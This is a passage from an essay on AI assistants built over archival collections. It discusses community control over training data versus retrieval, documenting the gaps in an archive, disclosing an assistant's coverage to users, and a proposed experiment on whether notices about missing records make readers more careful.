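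These objections conflict with the aim of making models more complete. If a community keeps its recordings out of training, commercial models will probably know less about it, and their answers may depend more on what outsiders wrote. But if the community allows training, it will find permission hard to withdraw later, because a developer can't simply delete one collection from a finished model. Retrieval gives the community more control, since the community can close the database, limit who may search it or remove a recording, though it would still need to trust whoever runs the assistant.

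### Telling users what is missing

Documenting a collection costs less than scanning it, and other remedies depend on that documentation. An assistant can't tell users what share of an archive it covers unless archivists have counted the rest, and a developer can't rebalance data by decade or language if nobody has labeled it. Digital Humanities Now's *Resource* (2026) introduces guidelines for archivists on preparing and documenting their collections before using AI on them. The guidelines are advisory, and their effect on AI answers is unknown.

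Some assistants already disclose part of their coverage. The European Parliament's assistant tells users to ask about the years 1952 to 1994 and about debates from 1999 to 2004, so a user with a question about 1997 knows to look elsewhere. This is more useful than the small print on the Luxembourg national library's chatbot, which warns that its answers may be inaccurate. Finn and Khosrowi doubt that general disclaimers help much, since people who lack independent knowledge of a subject can't tell when to apply them.

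Listing sources might even make users less careful. *Lighthouse* cites earlier research in which people trusted a chatbot's answers significantly more when they came with citations, even random ones. A user could take a list of ten documents as proof of thorough research, even if the archive holds another thousand that nobody has scanned.

Researchers could test whether better notices about missing records help readers. One group would get an archive assistant's answer with its sources, and the other would get the same answer and sources plus a sentence stating which years and record types the index leaves out. The researchers would then measure how many people in each group look for further evidence, and how confident each group is in a conclusion that the unscanned records contradict.
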